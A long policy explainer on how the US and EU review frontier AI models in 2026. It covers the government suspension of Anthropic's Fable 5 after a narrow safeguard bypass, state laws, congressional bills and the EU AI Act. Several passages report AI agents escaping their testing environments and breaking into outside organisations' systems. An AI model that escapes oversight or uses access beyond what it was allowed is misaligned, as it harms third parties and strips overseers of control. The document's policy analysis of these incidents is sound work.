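A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers haven't. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. This doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, who conducts it or how a company can challenge the result. The FDA publishes guidance on all three for drugs.

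### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Fable 5 had been through more outside testing than most AI products. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

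Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. With certain prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

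It is doubtful that the discovery justified this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But according to AsiaOne, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, saw no factual basis for the government's action. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry did. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

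Anthropic also had much less procedural protection than a drug company, which gets notice and a hearing before the FDA withdraws an approval. Anthropic had to comply at once and had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

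The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

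The main legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal publication Lawfare found the order at least "facially plausible" because of this rule. But Fable 5's users see only its answers. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers.

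The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it does not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model should not count as a transfer of the technology just because a foreign laboratory could send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay's reason is that giving a foreigner a finished piece of ordinary software is not a deemed export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code behind it.

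Another weakness was that the letter covered every foreign national, although the rule it relied on was about military intelligence in certain countries. A Canadian accountant lost access along with a Chinese intelligence officer. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government withdrew it a week later, which left little for a court to undo. The government could therefore use the same method on another model, and whether the method is legal remains unsettled.

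### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government researchers from CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government shut the product down, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

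On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

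Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff will work with the government's testers, and it will provide computing power for their research. So Anthropic, which had taken part in testing voluntarily, now had a strong reason to continue.

### OpenAI's limited release

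Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). There was no legal order. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview for about 20 approved customers. The company sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but its executives could not explain how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

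The limit applied to all three versions, including the flagship, Sol, and the fast, cheap one, Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that Sol had not reached the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default" but accepted it this time as the quickest way to a wider release.

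| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Licence requirement, three days after launch | Request, before launch |
| Legal power cited | Export controls | None |
| Who could use it at first | Nobody | About 20 customers |
| What ended the restriction | New safeguards and promises to the government | Further talks and testing |
| Full access | 1 July | 9 July |

### Is this approval?

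A White House official rejected press descriptions of GPT-5.6's release as a government approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement reported by Curi, adding that companies alone decide whether to release their models. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to receive such approval.

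The official was right that OpenAI could legally have refused. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's newest models offline, so refusing would have been very risky. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026). She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. For Anthropic, the official's statement was wrong during the second half of June, when the company needed a licence to let any foreigner use its models.

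The government also kept control over early access after both restrictions ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC's sources, that in mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed the administration's agreement on which partners would get their strongest hacking models. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

This still differs from pre-market approval for medicines. No rule requires every developer to wait for approval, and no published standard sets out what a company has to prove. The government can stop some releases but has no regular process for deciding which. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access to new models. In August, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and the basis for the Anthropic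 controls.

Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress would have to create that power, and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, proposes to do so. A legal process would probably be slower than sending a company a letter, but the company would know the test in advance and could appeal.

### The September accord

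On 29 September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. Companies that join agree to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Super Intelligence Force, a body that Trump named after his preferred term for AI, gave companies until 31 December to hire their auditors.

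The accord has no penalties, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News. Its structure resembles the accounting rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which also require internal controls, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. But those rules are law, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. A separate body also inspects the auditors. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, so it is unclear how independent those auditors can be.

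If a company falsely claimed to follow the accord, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, but a company that made no such claim would face no penalty under the accord for skipping the audit.

### What the tests leave out

The federal tests and restrictions concern national security, not whether a product is suitable for its users. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" because of its hacking ability, so the framework doesn't cover companion apps or toys built on weaker models, such as the Kumma teddy bear, even if they harm children.

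Even when the government examines a product that the public uses, it does not assess how well the product performs everyday tasks. CAISSI's good opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, does not cover the quality of its medical advice or tutoring. A companion chatbot needs months of testing, so a 30-day review would also be too short.

Security fixes can also make a product less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added to satisfy the government flags a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Lutnick's three published conditions for lifting the controls all concerned security, and none required Anthropic to measure how often the classifier disrupted ordinary use.

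## What do US state laws and the bills in Congress require?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will require the same from the start of 2027. None of these states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would require approval, but neither it nor any rival bill has become law. Most of these laws and bills aim to prevent catastrophes, so they would do little for a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot.

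### Three state laws

The three laws cover developers of frontier models and are separate from the states' rules on companion chatbots. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

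These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, and how they protect the model from theft. With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. A company must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

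An AI developer in California decides what to promise in its framework, including its risk thresholds, but it breaks the law if it ignores the framework. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their cars against government standards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the closest any of the three states came to restricting releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

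Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the only one of the three laws that requires large developers to pay for annual independent audits, but these don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are done yearly and not for each new model, a company could release a model shortly after one audit and sell it for most of a year before the next.

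California's incident reporting rule also has a gap, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or bodily injury. When AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, nobody was hurt, so the developers may not have had to report it under that rule. A federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

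### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of $1 million a day.

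Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill as banning release until a model meets safety criteria. But the bill would fine companies for failing to take part, so it is less clear that the government could stop a company that took part and got bad results. The bill left the permanent rules for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, supported the bill.

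Congress has not passed it. In 2026 most of the attention moved to bills that would put the Commerce Department in charge.

### Three proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who runs the tests and whether a company must wait for approval.

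| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Needed before release | Taking part in testing | Approval | No general approval | Meeting government standards |
| Who can block a model | Government, if the developer skips testing | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |

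Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers of advanced models need approval before release, as drug makers do for new drugs. Unlike with drugs, private organisations would do the verification.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original version with her, has not formally joined the revised one.

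The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or the company's own staff could use them. The models would have to meet government standards. Maloy argued, in terms close to those of drug law, that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

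The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three proposals and its timetable its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would start 18 months later, or about the end of 2028 if Congress passed the draft in mid-2027.

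That would be fast for Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike some drafts from earlier in 2026. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft that could have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their July version of the FRONTIER Act kept a narrower override. Federal rules would take precedence on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while states would generally keep their authority over how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft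 that would block unsafe models and override state laws.

### How private verifiers would work

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verification without federal safety standards. Larger developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years, would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed it.

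For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the framework is good enough. To get a licence, the organisation would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Two verifiers could therefore test for the same danger in different ways. Drug companies also design their own trials, but one agency judges all the results.

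The July text also defines acceptable safety by weighing benefits against risks, as drug regulators do. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. However, the definition doesn't require controlled trials of the benefits, and it counts only catastrophic risks against them.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives it a reason to be strict, but the penalty applies only if somebody notices the failure. If a poorly protected model had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one, and during that time a careless verifier would look as good as a careful one.

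The July text lets the department raise the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model, but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law could fail to cover them.

The July bill's emergency power would improve on the way the government took Fable 5 offline in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination. In June, Anthropic received only verbal evidence, and the narrow weakness Amazon found probably would not have met the bill's test.

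The July bill's duties would start sooner than most of those in the SAFE AI draft. The department would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors within about a year.

### Should the government set the standards?

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to the Senate on 16 September 2026 asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally, and asked that federal law not override stronger state laws.

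The coalition pointed to the AI systems that had escaped human oversight that summer. Those incidents are good evidence that companies' own controls can fail, but weaker evidence that the government would choose better ones, particularly when its testing centre is so small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that another proposal for compulsory government evaluation would be effective only if the centre could test every release without falling behind. But it added that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from scratch.

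Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, opposes fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, and that "freezing" rules in place will not work. He prefers competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results.

His objection is strong against standards written into a statute, which only Congress could update, but weaker against standards that a regulator can revise, as the FDA does with its guidance on trials. Measurement is a more serious problem, because the government cannot set a sensible pass mark for a danger that nobody can measure well. But private verifiers face the same problem, and each would have to solve it while competing for clients.

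Competition between evaluators could also weaken the tests. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which Politico published in October, would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act are meant to prevent this.

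Anthropic's draft would also make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or to an evaluator's. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that also signed the September letter, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

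A court hearing would have protected Anthropic from a sudden order like the one it received in June. But it would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug approval puts it on the manufacturer. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part of its proposal that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

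### Fifty people in a single incident

The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. It must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
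- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

California's law uses much the same definition. Suppose a popular chatbot told 200 people having heart attacks to stay at home, and all died. The death toll would be four times the threshold, but each death would probably be a separate incident, and bad medical advice is not on the definition's list. The death of one teenager after months of conversations with a companion app is even further from meeting the definition.

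The painkiller Vioxx would not have met a similar test either, because it harmed patients one at a time. The June draft left out the words "single incident", and that omission might have allowed regulators to count separate deaths together, but the July bill put the words back.

The other proposals appear to offer ordinary users little more. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers more concerns, including civil liberties and jobs, but applies only to the most heavily trained models. Schiff presented the MONITOR Act as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, so a company that builds a toy on somebody else's model would probably not need a licence. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That might help a hospital hacked by a runaway model, but probably not a patient who followed a chatbot's advice, because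 the patient is a user rather than a third party.

Even the September coalition treated consumer protection as a separate matter. It complained that companies had released products that endanger users, but it did not include further safety rules for children's chatbots in its list of minimum requirements.

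## What must an AI product pass before it is sold in the European Union?

Most consumer AI products do not have to pass a safety test before sale in the European Union. The maker of an ordinary chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI and must avoid a short list of banned practices. Systems classed as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants, will need a conformity assessment before sale, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Most makers will carry out this assessment themselves.

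### Four groups of rules

The *EU AI Act* (2024) regulates AI mainly according to its use. Its rules fall into four groups, and a product can come under more than one.

| Group | Examples | What the maker must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Keep the product off the market | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, safety parts of some products | Complete a conformity assessment before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
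| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfake generators | Tell users, mark AI-made content | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Document the model, summarise its training content; more for the most capable | August 2025 |

Two of the bans could affect companion apps and toys. A company may not sell AI that uses purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age or disability, to distort their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That likelihood of harm is hard to prove. The toy robot Miko 3, which told testers it would be "very sad" if they left, was arguably exploiting a child's age, but an authority would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

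Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps designed for this. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the maker has no reasonable safeguards. This is the closest thing in the Act to a safety requirement for an ordinary consumer product. A careful company would have to test its generator before release to know whether it complied, but it doesn't have to show anyone the results first. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

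### What an ordinary chatbot is spared

A general chatbot is not high-risk, because its maker does not offer it for any of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. As in medical device law, a product's intended purpose depends on what its maker says in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI therefore does not need to show that ChatGPT gives sound advice to a man with chest pain or helps a 13-year-old learn. ChatGPT also does not need a CE mark, the symbol that makers put on products to declare that they meet EU law.

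Customers may still use a chatbot for something on the high-risk list. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The chatbot's original maker must then help by sharing documents, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, the maker does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Some employers would probably ignore it, and they would then have to assess the system without help from the company that understands it best.

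### Assessing a tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Recruitment is one of the eight areas on the high-risk list, known as Annex III. The others are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The Act exempts tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as software that only puts every CV into the same format. A ranking tool is unlikely to qualify, since the European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists automated job matching and ranking as high-risk. In a similar example, the Commission says a matching system cannot use the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's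 *Employment Spotlight*, which describes the Commission's draft guidelines.

Before selling a new tool from 2 December 2027, the company will have to meet these main requirements:

- **Risk management.** It must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. For this tool, one risk is that it marks down women who took time off to raise children. The company must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
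- **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for biases in it. Records from employers who mostly hired men would be an obvious problem.
- **Documentation.** A technical file must explain how the tool works and how the company tested it. The tool must also keep automatic logs.
- **Human oversight.** Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, overrule it and stop it.
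- **Accuracy.** The tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is. The Act sets no minimum figure.

The company then assesses its own tool, and nobody outside the company has to examine it. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the legal text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company to check its quality management system and examine its technical file against the requirements. The company must also verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

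The company certifies its own tool, but its duties are far more detailed than those for a general chatbot. It has to define what the tool is for and measure how well it works for that purpose. Unlike a drug maker, the company does not have to compare its product with an alternative, such as ordinary recruitment, so a tool could pass even if employers who used it hired no better, or no more fairly, than before.

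### When a notified body must check

Makers of some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European technical standards that the EU has accepted as a way of meeting the law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If none exist for the system, or the maker applies them only in part, a notified body must check it, according to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. For the other seven areas in Annex III, makers always assess their own systems, though the Commission has the power to change that.

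The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical file. It can ask for more evidence, demand further tests or run its own, and it audits the maker periodically afterwards. If it refuses a certificate, the product cannot go on sale. This is the part of the Act most like drug review, except that the maker can usually choose the notified body and pays it.

The Omnibus added a different procedure for companies that develop both the model and the system. If such a company's biometric system needs an outside check, the Commission is responsible for the check but must assign it to a notified body. The company still pays the notified body directly.

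AI in a product that already has its own safety rules follows the procedure for that product. For example, a notified body assesses a high-risk medical device under the device rules and also checks it against the AI Act's requirements.

A maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This works like the FDA's change control plans for medical software, except that the maker of a recruitment tool would approve its own plan.

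### A talking toy

EU toy law, like US toy law, mainly concerns physical dangers. The checks required by a 2009 directive don't cover what a talking toy says to a child. Before sale, the maker must assess chemical, mechanical, electrical and similar hazards. It can certify the toy itself if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it must send the toy to a notified body.

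The AI Act's high-risk rules could fill that gap from August 2028, but it is uncertain whether they will apply. They cover AI that serves as a "safety component" of a toy. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The chatbot inside Kumma, the teddy bear that explained how to strike a match, was there to entertain. But a child could get burned by following its instructions, so a regulator could reasonably call the chatbot a safety component. Its worst failure was describing sexual role play, but the argument for physical danger is weaker in that case.

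The toy must also belong to a category for which product law provides an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, a toy does not meet this condition if it needs such an assessment only because its Wi-Fi might interfere with radio signals. Even the maker of a high-risk toy could avoid assessment by a notified body by applying harmonised standards that covered all the requirements of both toy law and the AI Act.

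The Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in late 2025, deals with the problem more directly. It replaces the directive on 1 August 2030, about five years after PIRG published its tests of Kumma. Makers of digital toys will still write their own safety assessments, but they will have to consider risks to children's mental health, which should cover a toy that talks about sex or pressures a child to keep playing.

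| | General chatbot | Talking toy | Applicant-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI Act rules | Transparency | Transparency, possibly high-risk | High-risk |
| AI assessment before sale | None | None until August 2028, then only if high-risk | From December 2027 |
| Who carries it out | Nobody | Maker or notified body | Maker |
| Who enforces the Act | AI Office, if one company made both chatbot and model | National authority | Usually a national authority |

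### Why the high-risk rules are late

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, Parliament and the Council agreed to it in June 2026, and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices.

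The European Union gives two main reasons in the law's preamble. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to show that they complied "without finalized benchmarks", according to the law firm Cooley. Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the deal made the rules "more workable in practice", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

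Critics replied that people would go without protection for longer. The EU's data protection authorities raised this concern in a joint opinion in January 2026, pointing to how fast AI was developing. More than a hundred civil society groups had already opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a retreat on fundamental rights.

The missing standards are a good reason to delay the rules for biometric systems, because without a standard every maker would need a notified body, and there might not have been enough of these bodies. They are a weaker reason to delay the rules for recruitment tools. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the makers of these tools assess themselves with or without one. Before a standard is finished, a company can still check whether its software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and record the results. Legislators could have started with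 duties like these and postponed the rest.

The delay also gives companies 16 more months to put recruitment tools on the market before the rules start. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the Omnibus, a maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units without an assessment. Software changes often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption, but a company might put off an improvement to keep it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

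### Duties for the most capable models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that use them. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

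The developer must notify the Commission of such a model, even if it is still in training. It must also evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These obligations have applied since August 2025, but developers of models released before then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

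The EU definition of a serious incident is much broader than those in American frontier laws. It includes any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is more than 50 people. In Europe, a developer could therefore have to report a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot, if it accepted that the chatbot had contributed.

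Most of the relevant developers follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sets out in advance the level of risk it will accept. For each new model, it sends a report on the model's risks and tests to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also normally brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It must report a death within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

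Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because, unlike harmonised standards, they do not lead authorities to presume that a company meets the law. The larger weakness, compared with drug approval, is that the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before release.

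### Can the AI Office hold back a model?

The AI Office can have a dangerous model taken off the market, but it has no clear power to block a model's release. According to the Commission's guide to Article 92, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and to evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

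The office's powers before release are less clear. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Still, developers must notify the Commission of a powerful model during training and, under the code, should manage its risks throughout development. The office may therefore know about a model months before release and can press the developer to delay it. If the developer released it anyway, the office's legal authority to act would be strongest after the release.

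Two incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed this uncertainty. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also notes. The exemption for testing before release gives the companies a possible defence, but a weaker one if the test reached other people's computers.

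So far the office has moved cautiously. It prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Its capacity is also limited, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

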